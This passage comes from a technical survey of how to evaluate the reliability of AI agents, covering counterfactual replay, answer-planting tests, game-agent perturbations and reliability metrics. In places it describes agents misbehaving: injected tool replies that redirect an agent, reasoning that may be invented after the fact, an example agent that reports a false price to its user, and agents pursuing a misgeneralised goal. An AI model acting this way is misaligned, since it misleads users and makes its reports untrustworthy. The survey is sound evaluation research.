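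The timing fits this explanation at least as well as Lee's. Successful and failed runs followed the usual path about equally closely for the first half. A clear difference appeared only toward the end, when a failing agent may already be in trouble. Lee interprets this as gradual drift, citing the finding that one unusual call makes the next 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual. But an agent that starts a repair or a side search often needs several calls to finish it, so unusual calls would cluster even if they did no harm.

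Part of the difference also comes from how Lee measures adherence. In the paper's example, the three usual tools fetch data, write a file and declare the task finished. The successful run took six steps. The failed run made the same first five choices, switched to another way of fetching data, and ended after another 32 unusual calls without writing the file. The missing file lowers the run's adherence and is also what makes the run a failure.

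Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by the 75% mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody restarted any runs to test this. The estimate assumes that restarted runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do, but a restarted run is a new attempt and could stray too. Attempts in the 515 mixed pairs succeeded 49% of the time overall, so restarting would probably raise the success rate by about half as much as Lee estimates.

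The study comes closer than AgentLens to testing whether unusual successes repeat less often. Successful runs had an average adherence of 0.665 when the model passed all three attempts and 0.644 when it failed at least one. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small, and the comparison is across different tasks and models, so easier tasks could account for it.

As with AgentLens, the usual path comes from runs in which nothing was deliberately changed. If a tool stops working halfway through, an agent that stays on that path will fail, so leaving it may be a sign of recovery.

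### What the written reasoning can show

A trajectory often includes the agent's reasoning, but a sentence such as "the fare may have changed, so I'll look again" may not reflect the agent's actual policy. Reasoning can improve performance without describing how the agent reached its decision, a distinction that *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) draws for models that control vehicles. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) points to evidence that agents' plans and reasons for using a tool can be justifications made up afterward.

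*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) cites work in which researchers could sometimes decode a model's answer before its reasoning began. In the paper's own experiments, however, the reasoning clearly mattered. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, had to move files without touching locked ones. Sometimes the system announced that a file's lock had switched, but not whether the file was now locked or unlocked, so the model had to work this out from the history.

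Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it did not reason, and in between 1.4% and 2.3% when it reasoned before each action. When the researchers gave the agent reasoning written for a history with one different lock, the agent acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it.

The experiments also tested the effect of outdated notes. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly written that a file was unlocked, and the system then announced a switch that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when its notes stayed in the context and in 10 when the researchers removed them. With both the notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the reasoning wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked, so a reader could have found the mistake in the text.

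The text may have been so informative because the task takes several steps, which these models work out much better in writing. Comparing £142 with £135 takes almost no working out, so an agent could choose a flight without writing anything that explains the choice. Reasoning text is therefore probably weaker evidence in the flight task, and an agent that doesn't mention a fare rise may still have noticed it.

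*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carried out the decisions they stated but often drew the wrong conclusion from the reasoning before it. The measured rate of mismatch between stated and actual decisions differed by a factor of about ten depending on whether the researchers searched the text for key phrases or had the agent mark its decision explicitly. An evaluator who counts such mismatches automatically should check a sample by hand.

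Actions are firmer evidence than explanations, but they too can fail to show what an agent relied on. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of agents that investigate before taking consequential actions, describes its analysis as capturing "observable support rather than internal reliance". A second visit to the results page shows that the current fare was available to the agent, but the agent might have bought the morning flight whatever the page showed. In that study, agents sometimes went ahead even when the researchers withheld the decisive evidence.

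### What to record from each run

The agent's messages are only part of the record a reader needs, which Kirgis and colleagues divide into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs include every instruction and tool setting the agent received, which can come from the benchmark, the agent software and the model's provider. The outputs include what the grader saw, the standard it applied and its decision. To study changing conditions, the evaluator also needs a timestamped record of the environment, because a trajectory alone can't show that a fare rose after the agent looked.

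The reader can then fill in the same form for each run.

| What to record | In the flight task |
|---|---|
| The fact that the action depended on | The morning flight is the cheapest |
| When the agent last read it, and its true value at the time of the action | Read at £120 during the search, £128 at the payment |
| Whether the agent looked again before acting | No second visit to the results page |
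| Whether its statements match what the tools returned | It tells the user that the flight cost £120, which is false |
| Whether it checked the result | It never opens the finished booking |
| Failed attempts, and what it changed before trying again | None |
| Broken rules, and whether each would matter after a change | It wrote to the user while calling a tool, which wouldn't matter |
| What the grader checked | The flight number, but not the agent's message about the price |
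| Relevant reasoning, quoted separately from the actions | "The morning flight is cheapest, so I'll book it" |
| The change that would test the suspected weakness | Raise the morning fare to £142 before the payment |

The reader should fill in the rows about the agent's behaviour before learning whether the run passed, because knowing the result makes it easy to see good judgement in a success and carelessness in a failure. For the same reason, the sample should include failed runs. If agents skip the second look as often when they pass as when they fail, skipping it doesn't explain the failures in that test, though it could still be dangerous if the environment changed in a different way.

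How many runs to read depends on the question. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a few confirmed incidents can be enough when the concern is a rare but disastrous action, such as deleting a database. The main risk then is missing an incident, so the search should be broad even if it produces false alarms. Estimating how often an agent skips a check requires a random sample, and two people should read some of the same runs to see whether they agree.

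## Changing one thing to find what a success depended on

To find out whether the price on a reopened results page affected an agent's choice, an evaluator can go back to just before the payment, change the price and let the agent continue.

### Rerunning the flight task from the middle

The evaluator first lets the agent search, see the morning flight at £120 and note that it is the cheapest. The test then has five steps:

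1. Save the environment and the agent's history, meaning everything in its context, just after it has noted the fare.
2. Restore both into two identical copies.
3. Raise the morning fare to £142 in one copy and leave the other alone.
4. Let the agent continue from each copy many times, restoring the saved state before each attempt.
5. Compare how often it buys the morning flight in the two copies.

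Suppose the agent buys the morning flight in 49 of 50 unaltered continuations and in 14 of 50 after the fare rise. This drop of 70 percentage points means its choice usually depended on the current fare. An agent that relied on its notes would buy the morning flight about 49 times in both sets. The evaluator should compare choices as well as successes here, because the fare rise changes which flight is right.

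All the continuations share one history, so differences in how the agent searched can't explain the result. But the result holds only for that saved moment. To learn about the agent in general, an evaluator has to repeat the test from many runs, and the earlier sample-size calculations apply again.

A simulator can return to the saved moment in two ways. *WhatIf* (2026), which simulates many language-model agents responding to an emergency, saves each agent's prompt history and the state of the simulated world after every round. *SocioVerse2* (2026), another social simulator, starts from the beginning and replays the recorded actions without asking the models to choose again. It also restores those actions to the agents' memories, so each agent reaches the branching point with the same past.

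### Changing the environment, the observation or the history

An evaluator could change the environment by raising the fare on the site, change what the agent reads next, or change its record of what it has already read. In the table, the observation edit shows the agent a freshly loaded results page in both copies, but changes the morning fare in one. The history edit changes the old fare in the agent's notes, while the site still charges £120.

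| Agent | Environment edit: the site charges £142 | Observation edit: a fresh page shows £142 | History edit: the notes say £142 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads the fares and uses them | Switches to midday | Switches to midday | Buys morning |
| Buys from its notes without looking | Buys morning | Switches only if it uses a price put in front of it | Switches to midday |
| Rereads out of habit, then buys from its notes | Buys morning | Buys morning | Switches to midday |
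| Always buys the morning flight | Buys morning | Buys morning | Buys morning |

The environment edit tests what matters to the user, whether the agent finds out about the new fare and acts on it, but three of the four agents respond to it in the same way. The observation edit distinguishes an agent that didn't look from one that looked but didn't use what it saw. The history edit shows whether the agent's choice depended on the old note.

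An earlier mistake can affect an agent through both the environment and the history. Suppose the agent booked the wrong hotel before turning to the flight. If the evaluator corrects only the agent's record of that booking, they measure the direct effect of what the agent remembers in the current environment, where the wrong booking still exists and the agent may encounter it later. To measure the mistake's total effect, the evaluator has to branch from a point before the mistake or correct both the record and the booking.

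### The case for executed counterfactuals

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that researchers should run this kind of test before blaming a failure on something in an agent's history. More often, a person or a language model reads finished runs and names the cause. The seven failure categories of Wang, Bai and colleagues, described earlier, come from such readings of more than 3,100 trajectories. But a finished trajectory doesn't show whether an error caused the failure or only accompanied it. For example, one set of failure labels that Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss includes missing verification, which the labels' creators also found in many successful runs.

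Their own attempt at an explanation without intervention shows another danger, that of mistaking a benchmark's makeup for a cause. In a set of safety tests, 84.9% of the unsafe runs had received the malicious content through a service's response, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered it that way. The first figure therefore mostly reflects how the benchmark was built and gives little evidence that service responses are unusually dangerous.

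They describe four kinds of edit to the history, each made while the environment stays fixed.

| Edit | Example in the flight task | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repair an error | The agent misread £120 as £210, and the evaluator corrects the note | Whether the misreading caused the failure |
| Change the apparent source | The agent's own note about the fare now appears as a result from the site | Whether the agent trusts some sources more than others |
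| Substitute neutral text of the same length | An irrelevant conversation replaces the earlier search for hotels | Whether length alone caused the failure |
| Insert an error | A false fare appears in an otherwise correct history | Whether that kind of error would mislead the agent |

Researchers had used each kind before, and some of the effects were large. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, found that models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same words appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory instead of their own reasoning. An agent might therefore question a stale fare in a tool result but accept it in its own notes.

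Under the proposed reporting standard, researchers who claim that an agent failed because of something in its history should support the claim with continuations in which they removed, replaced or re-attributed that item, or with a method validated against such continuations. Researchers should also publish a "replay certificate", a measurement of how closely an unedited restored run matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found several earlier methods that resume from a saved or rebuilt state, but none that reported this measurement.

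That standard is reasonable for a claim about causes, but demanding for researchers who only want a list of possible weaknesses. Reading trajectories is still a good way to decide what to edit. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet met the standard themselves, because they have not run the full experiment they propose.

### Why a perfect copy can still behave differently

Their case for the certificate rests on an experiment without a language model. In a test environment whose tools can fail at random, a script that already knew the right answers retried after each failure. They saved the environment partway through 24 runs, restored it, and compared what happened next with the rest of the original run. The saved and restored states were identical according to a digital fingerprint of their contents.

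| What they compared | States that diverged, tools failing 5% of the time | States that diverged, tools failing 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same random seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| A restored copy with the original run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| A state rebuilt from the recorded actions with the original run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
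| A restored copy with the original run, after a repair | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The program decided which tool calls would fail by reading down a fixed list of random numbers. The saved state didn't include the program's position in the list, so every restored copy started from the top. As a result, the copies matched each other but not the original. Saving the position fixed this.

An evaluator who checked only that the copies matched would have missed the problem. Final scores wouldn't have revealed it either, because the script retried until it succeeded and got the same grade every time. A language-model agent might change its plan in response to an extra failure, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test this.

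If both branches start from the same restored copy, comparing them is still fair, but it may not explain the original run. Suppose the payment tool timed out in the original run and the agent gave up. The tool works in the restored copies, so the edited and unedited branches both succeed, and the evaluator learns nothing about the timeout.

How closely a restored run must match the original depends on the question. To explain one particular run, the evaluator needs the same random events to recur. To learn what the agent usually does from that point, the evaluator only needs restored and original continuations to produce the same outcomes in the same proportions, within a margin set beforehand. Exact repetition may be impossible when another company hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, and the replies matched in none of four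 comparisons, compared with all 34 on a server they controlled.

Restoring can also fail without raising an error. In AppWorld, the simulated apps described earlier, the program kept using a database in memory and ignored the restored files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp noticed only because they compared the contents after restoring.

### Exact replay in a physics simulator

A simulator built for interventions avoids most of these problems. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) introduces Interphyre, a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles in which an agent decides where to place a ball. Interphyre can save a scene, restore it into two branches and alter one. With a fixed random seed, an unaltered replay matches the original bit for bit.

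One of its puzzles shows why this precision matters. The agent drops a red ball on a catapult to throw a green ball at a target 3.50 units to the right. In one run, a drop from height −0.5 sent the green ball to 4.78, a drop from 0.0 sent it to −0.92, behind the catapult, and a drop from −0.25 sent it to 3.29, which was close enough to succeed. At some heights, changing the drop by only about 0.01 greatly changes where the green ball goes. If a restored scene were off by that much, the evaluator couldn't tell whether an edit or the restoration error had changed the result.

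Chandra and colleagues also changed one thing across whole runs to find out what their agent's successes depended on. They varied how much the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could learn from the simulator during the test, while its written strategies from earlier practice stayed fixed. On the two hardest puzzles, it succeeded 19% of the time with no feedback, or 45% with no feedback but longer reasoning. That rose to 90% when it learned only whether each attempt had worked, and 91% with full measurements. Its success depended heavily on being able to test ideas and hardly at all on the detailed measurements, though part of the jump to 90% may come from having several tries.

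### How much imperfect replay matters

Most software environments fall short of Interphyre's precision. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, call a saved state "forkable" if any fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of results from the restored copy as from the original. They use such states to train coding agents. At up to four steps of a training run, they restore the state, have the model take a different action and let it finish. The credit for the original action is

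credit = *R*(original run) − *R*(branch),

where *R* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

In one case, the agent read a test file at its third step and then fixed the bug. In the branch, it read the documentation at that step instead and failed, so reading the test file received a credit of 1. This single pair is weak evidence that reading the file made the difference, just as a single pair of clean and perturbed runs is weak evidence about the effect of a change. Training averages over tens of thousands of branches, but an evaluator explaining one run has to repeat both continuations.

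To test imperfect replay, the researchers replaced the output of some replayed steps with output from another run of the same step. With 0%, 5% and 10% of steps affected, the trained model solved 36.2%, 35.6% and 34.8% of SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training. Using two branches per step instead of one raised the scores to 36.6%, 36.0% and 35.4%.

The decline is gradual, but each score comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be chance. The experiment also measured how well the model learned, which is a rough guide to how much error an evaluator can tolerate when explaining a run. The artificial errors were about as likely to help a branch as to hurt it.

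Errors that always push in one direction are worse, because averaging doesn't remove them. If restoring the flight site always logs the agent out, every restored branch includes an extra login, which some runs will fail. Li, Wang and colleagues compare a restored branch with the original run, so this fault would make the original action look better than it was. An evaluator can avoid most of the bias by restoring the unaltered continuations too, since the extra login then affects both sides of the comparison.

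They also run a known correct solution to each task three times, with different seeds and test orders, and drop the task as unreliable if the results differ. This removed 6.8% of candidate tasks from one source and 9.4% from another. The check is a sensible minimum, but it compares only final results, which stayed the same throughout Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment even when the runs diverged.

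### AcquaBench: the right answer, a wrong answer and neither

Some questions about luck can be tested without restarting an agent from the middle of a task. Luo and Peng's test, AcquaBench, checks whether an agent's success depended on finding the answer stated in a source. It runs each question from the beginning under three conditions. In the first, the agent can search only the material that the question's designers intended. In the second, one source also contains a sentence giving the correct answer. In the third, the same sentence in the same source gives a wrong answer of a similar type and length.

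One question was who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. Without the planted sentence, the model gave three wrong names. With the correct sentence it answered Alain Robbe-Grillet, and with the altered sentence it gave the wrong name the researchers had planted.

The main experiment used 135 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. Each model answered every question through four interfaces, presented as a search engine, a tool, a memory and another agent, for 540 runs per condition. Because all four drew on the same collection of sources, they are four presentations of one test, and the researchers grouped the results by question in the analysis.

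| Model | Neither | Correct answer planted | Wrong answer planted | Correct minus neither | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 points | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 points | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 points | 19.1 points |

The difference in score between planting the correct answer and planting no answer measures how much the score rises when the answer is available. Some of that rise could come from effects unrelated to the answer, such as the extra sentence changing what the agent searches for next. Scores were 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct answer planted than with the wrong one. This comparison removes effects that the two planted sentences share, and it shows that success depended on whether the planted value was correct.

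The larger gap combines help from the right answer with harm from the wrong one, since planting the wrong answer lowered success by 7 to 8 points compared with planting nothing. The smaller figure, 11.3 to 18.0 points, measures how much a leaked answer inflates a score.

A leak can also hide a real difference between models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.0 points higher than Qwen2.5-14B without the planted answer and 0.6 points lower with it. The 0.6-point gap is too small to show that the order reversed.

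### Seeing an answer and using it

The wrong-answer condition shows directly that an agent can see a planted answer without using it, so exposure alone does not prove use. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 347 runs under this condition, and in 336 of them it had received the source containing the wrong answer before it replied.

The same caution applies when the planted answer is correct. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 450 of those runs, but there were only 68 where it saw the planted source and had failed the same question without it. In the other 382, it either never saw the planted answer or also succeeded without it.

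Even the 68 are not all certain. In a follow-up with Llama-3.1-8B, which matched the style of the planted text more closely, planting the correct answer turned 43.8% of earlier failures into successes. Planting the wrong answer turned 13.8% into successes, presumably because any change to a source can change what the agent does next. Some of the successes with the correct answer probably happened for the same reason, so the comparison is better evidence about the average effect than about any one run.

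Reading trajectories can also miss cases where an agent used an answer found in its sources. Luo and Peng built a detector that checks whether a single source covers both the question and the agent's reply. It worked well when one sentence revealed the answer. They then split the answer across two sources, one saying that a film was dedicated to a coded name and the other explaining the code. The correct answer still beat the wrong one by 11.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 14.6 for Qwen2.5-32B, but the detector now tended to score runs that had used the answer lower than runs that had not.

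The models are small and old by current standards, and the questions all come from one collection, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to other agents. The three-way comparison does carry over to tasks like the flight task, where an evaluator could plant a note naming the cheapest flight, plant a matched note naming the wrong one, or leave no note.

### When either of two things would have been enough

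Changing one thing at a time can miss a dependence. Suppose the morning fare rises to £142, and the agent both rereads the results page and receives an email alert about the rise. Either alone would have been enough for it to switch flights, so removing only one would not change the outcome.

| Email alert | Results page | What the agent buys |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives | Shows £142 | Midday |
| Removed | Shows £142 | Midday |
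| Arrives | Still shows £120 | Midday |
| Removed | Still shows £120 | Morning |

The agent still succeeds if the evaluator removes the alert or leaves the old fare on the page, but it fails if the evaluator does both. It therefore needed either the alert or the updated fare. An evaluator who made only one change at a time would wrongly conclude that it needed neither. Each additional source doubles the number of combinations, so in practice the evaluator has to choose which sources to test together.

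Replacing an item with a false one can reveal more than removing it. An agent that copies an answer from a planted source may still succeed when the source is removed, if it can work out the answer itself. For this reason, Luo and Peng label a success "ambiguous" when the agent succeeds both with and without the planted answer. If the source gives a wrong answer, an agent that copies it will fail. That would explain why their models did worse with a wrong answer than with none.

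### Histories that the agent would never produce

Editing an agent's history can introduce contradictions that affect the result. If the evaluator changes £120 to £142 in the agent's notes but leaves its comment that the morning flight is the cheapest, the agent may react to the contradiction. Deleting the comment doesn't fully solve this, because an agent that had really seen £142 would have planned to buy the midday flight and might already have opened the page for it.

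The safest remedy is to make the change earlier and let the agent write the rest itself. The evaluator restores the run to just before the search, has the site show £142, and lets the agent continue. This is less precise, because the branches then differ in everything the agent did after the search. When a later edit is unavoidable, the evaluator can compare it with an equally long edit to something irrelevant, which shows how much editing alone disturbs the agent. The disturbance can be large, as in the calendar experiments, where tidy histories made agents check their work more often.

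### Live services and cost

An evaluator can't restore a real airline's website to an earlier state. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rolling back a digital state from compensating for an action in the world. Cancelling a ticket compensates for buying it. The airline keeps a record of the purchase, the refund may take days, and someone else may buy the seat, so a second attempt doesn't start under the same conditions.

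The usual substitute is a simulated copy of the service. Wang, He and colleagues recommend listing every way the copy differs from the original, including its timing, what the agent can see, which actions it can undo and who can authorise them. They propose a method and report no experiments with it, but the list is useful because any of these differences could change the agent's behaviour. Results from a branch run in the copy may therefore not hold for the original service.

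Another option is to replay recorded replies, as Li, Wang and colleagues do for tasks that contact outside websites. This works only while the agent sends requests that are in the recording. The agent is most likely to send a new request, such as a search for midday flights, in an altered branch, so recordings tend to fail in the branches where the evaluator most needs them.

Branching can also add computing time. Training with restored branches took Li, Wang and colleagues 321 hours of processor time on H100 chips, compared with 188 for the same number of ordinary runs. The continuations were short because each reused the first part of a run, but restoring the saved states took longer than generating the continuations. When the researchers made restoring and replaying use four times as much computation within a fixed computing budget, the advantage over ordinary training disappeared.

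Explaining failures takes fewer branches than training, but more than a few. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose an experiment with 288 saved states from 144 tasks, eight versions of the history for each state, and three continuations for each version, which comes to 6,912 continuations per model. They estimate that it could detect differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points. An evaluator with less money can test only the few steps where the trajectory suggests a dependence and a mistake would be costly, such as just before a payment.

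## How far a tested result extends to untested changes

Suppose an agent has bought the midday flight in all 300 runs in which the morning fare rose to £142, and reruns from saved states have shown that it uses the fare on the reopened page. Its user can trust it to handle that fare rise. But the airline might start charging for cabin bags, or the site might switch to another currency, and the 300 runs contain no direct evidence about either change. An evaluator can defend a claim only about changes similar to those tested, so the scope of the claim depends on which changes count as similar.

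### What 300 runs without a failure can rule out

If an agent fails each run with probability *p* and the runs are independent, it gets through *n* runs without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. The limit is 1% for 300 runs and 9.5% for 30. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%, so an evaluator can't dismiss that run as a fluke and still report 1%.

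The limit applies only to the population that the evaluator sampled at random. The examples below show three ways to use 300 runs, assuming the agent passes them all.

| Runs | Independent draws | 95% upper limit | What the limit describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fare rise, 300 times | 300 | 1% | The failure rate with that fare rise |
| 300 changes drawn at random from a long list, one run each | 300 | 1% | The average failure rate over the list |
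| 10 changes drawn at random from the list, 30 runs each | 10 | 26% | The average failure rate over the list |

The last limit is so high because 30 runs of one change count as a single draw, like repeated runs of one task.

Changes may also be more or less common in use than on the list. If no kind of change is more than *c* times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most *c* times the rate in the test. With *c* = 5, a limit of 1% in the test becomes a limit of 5% in use. If the test left out a kind of change that occurs in use, no value of *c* is large enough, and the agent could fail every time that change occurs.

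### Game players that relied on the wrong cue

Agents that play Atari games can pass one kind of change and fail another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) introduces HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 modified versions of the games, many simpler than the originals. The researchers took agents trained only on the original games and tested them on the modified ones.

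In Pong, each player moves a paddle to return a ball. The computer opponent follows the ball, so its position is a good guide to where the ball is. Earlier research had found that an agent can appear to track the ball while relying on the opponent. The modified version makes the opponent "lazy", which should make the game no harder for someone watching the ball. Scores run from −21 to 21. With the lazy opponent, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15, and the score of PPO, another widely used learning method, fell from 18 to −15. A third method, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6.

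These games all used sticky actions, the random repeats that had made the Brute's memorised action lists fail. DQN and PPO could therefore win despite unreliable controls, but that robustness didn't extend to a change in the opponent's behaviour.

Even two changes that sound alike can give opposite results. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the researchers stopped the traffic in two ways.

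| Learning method | Original score | All cars stopped | All cars stopped at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 | 8 | 39 |
| MDQN | 34 | 0 | 40 |
| C51 | 32 | 0 | 34 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 11 |

An evaluator who tried only the first version would conclude that IMPALA was the only one of the four that could handle stationary traffic, but the second version suggests that the other three can and IMPALA can't.

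To check that the modified games weren't harder, the researchers had people practise an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then play both versions. They tested 15 games, with at least eight people on each. People improved on 13 of the modified games, while IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10. The comparison favours people somewhat, because they could learn during their 15 minutes with the modified game. But it shows that most of the changes hadn't made the games harder.

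### The coin at the end of the level

An earlier experiment shows why a large and varied set of tests may still leave out the variation that matters. CoinRun is a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

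The agents could still jump and avoid enemies skilfully, but they used these skills to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. On the training levels, running right and fetching the coin produced the same result, so testing on any number of those levels could not have shown which goal the agents had learned.

An agent can also get a moved coin by luck. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, trained an agent on 100,000 levels. The agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of the successes probably came from running into the coin on the way to the end. The 3.63-point difference might only reflect greater skill at staying alive.

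Slightly varying the coin's position during training helped agents a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

There is no general rule for how much variety is enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

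It's also hard to guess which cue an agent will follow. Researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. Colour and shape had worked equally well as cues during training, but the agent went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned to follow colour.

### Holding back whole families of changes

In the flight task, an evaluator could develop an agent using fare rises of £5, £10 and £20, then test it on a rise of £15. An agent that follows a simple rule such as "reread the fares before paying" would pass all four. A harder test holds back a whole family of changes, meaning all those that the same simple rule would handle. For example, the evaluator could develop the agent with changed fares and renamed form fields, then test it on changed baggage rules. Repeating this with a different family held back each time shows whether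 the result depends on which family the evaluator chose.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide unusually direct evidence in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* that skill with one family of changes may not carry over to another. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, to use tools for map searches and calculations. They then added different kinds of disturbance to the training examples and tested each resulting model on four kinds of change.

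The first three results columns show the change in accuracy from unchanged tasks, in percentage points. The last column shows the share of impossible tasks that the model correctly refused.

| Disturbances in training | A familiar tool's description forbids its use | A reply directs the agent to another tool | The required order of tools is reversed | Refused after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
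| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected replies | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Unrecoverable errors | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Reworded tool names and descriptions | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

An evaluator who tested the model from the third row only on fatal errors would see a nearly perfect score. The same model's score fell 36.5 points when a tool's reply contained an instruction to use another tool. Training on unexpected replies nearly eliminated that drop, but barely affected refusals or tasks with the order reversed.

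Practice with reworded tool names also helped the model when the order of the tools was reversed. This transfer would have been hard to predict, because the two changes seem to have little in common. Lv and colleagues suggest that the rewording made the model read the tools' descriptions instead of relying on familiar names. A family of changes that looks new to an evaluator may therefore test a skill the agent has already practised.

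*AgentPerturb* offers a way to measure this overlap across twelve kinds of edit. Xu and colleagues calculated how much each kind lowered the score on each task, then compared these losses between kinds using rank correlations that controlled for the model and its clean score. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the tasks by lost score gave the same order for both kinds of edit.

The average correlation was 0.45 for edits to the same part of the agent's input, such as two edits to the user's request. It was 0.37 for edits of the same type, such as two omissions, and 0.39 for pairs that shared neither. One pair had a correlation of 0.13, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.46. Squaring 0.45 gives about 0.2, so even within the same part of the input, how much one kind of edit hurt each task accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how much the other did. Each run happened only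 once, and the resulting noise probably hides some of the overlap.

An evaluator needs many families, because each counts as roughly one draw when the question is about new families. If an agent passed five families drawn at random from all possible families, it could still fail up to 45% of the full set under the zero-failure formula. The families in real evaluations aren't even a random sample, since evaluators choose the ones they can think of and build.

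### Severity, timing and the worst family

Within a family, an evaluator can vary how large the change is and when it happens. If the morning fare is £136 instead of £142, the agent should still make the same switch, but the difference is much easier to overlook. The fare could also rise just after the search, or after the agent has reread the page once but before it reaches the payment form. Passing all these versions supports a claim about a range of fare rises instead of a single one.

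*AgentCE-Bench* (2026) varies severity by randomly rejecting none, 10% or 30% of tool calls. Performance fell noticeably at 10% and further at 30%, with the largest drops on tasks that had more missing items to fill in and more decoys. An agent that tolerates a 10% rejection rate on easy tasks may therefore not tolerate it on hard ones. An evaluator also can't test only the largest change and assume that smaller ones are easier, because a small false statement in a tool's description can do more harm than removing the tool.

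An average over families of perturbations can hide a serious weakness. In *ToolRobustBench*, models averaged 97.9% success on clean cases and scored between 66.4% and 76.6% overall under perturbation. But when the perturbation corrupted or shortened what a tool returned, average success was only 45.5%, and no model reached 60%. A buyer whose agent depends on unreliable data feeds needs to know the 45.5% figure.

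The worst score somewhat exaggerates the agent's weakness, because the lowest of several noisy results is partly bad luck. If an agent's true success rate is 80% in each of four families and it makes 25 runs in each, its lowest observed score will average about 72%. The evaluator can correct for this by testing the agent on new cases from the apparent worst family and reporting the second result.

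New cases also guard against an agent that has already seen the test. The HackAtari researchers warn that agents may overfit to their modifications as the collection becomes popular. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recommends benchmarks that generate their own variations, for instance by renaming fields or reordering replies. For the flight task, once the model's training has ended, a program could draw a new route, set of fares and moment of change for each run. The model could not have memorised the answers, but if it had trained on thousands of other fare rises, it would still be familiar with this kind of change.

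### Two years of reliability scores

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* is the broadest attempt to track whether newer models behave more dependably. Its researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They measured consistency by running every task five times. If *p_t* is the share of successful runs on task *t* and there are *T* tasks, then

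outcome consistency = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p_t* − 1)².

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, 0.36 if 80% succeed, and 0 if half succeed. The full consistency score also measures whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar amounts of time and money across runs.

For robustness, they compared accuracy with and without a disturbance:

robustness = min(accuracy with the disturbance / accuracy without it, 1).

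The overall robustness score is the average of three separate scores, for tool faults (injected with a probability of 20%), changes to data formats and tool interfaces, and reworded instructions. The cap at 1 discards lucky gains but keeps unlucky losses, so a score slightly below 1 may be noise.

An agent can score well by luck under both definitions. The agent that always buys from its old notes would score a perfect 1 on both at £128, and would still score 1 for consistency at £142, where it always fails.

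Accuracy rose steadily across these models, while overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success, rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks. Outcome consistency stayed low, and newer models didn't reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

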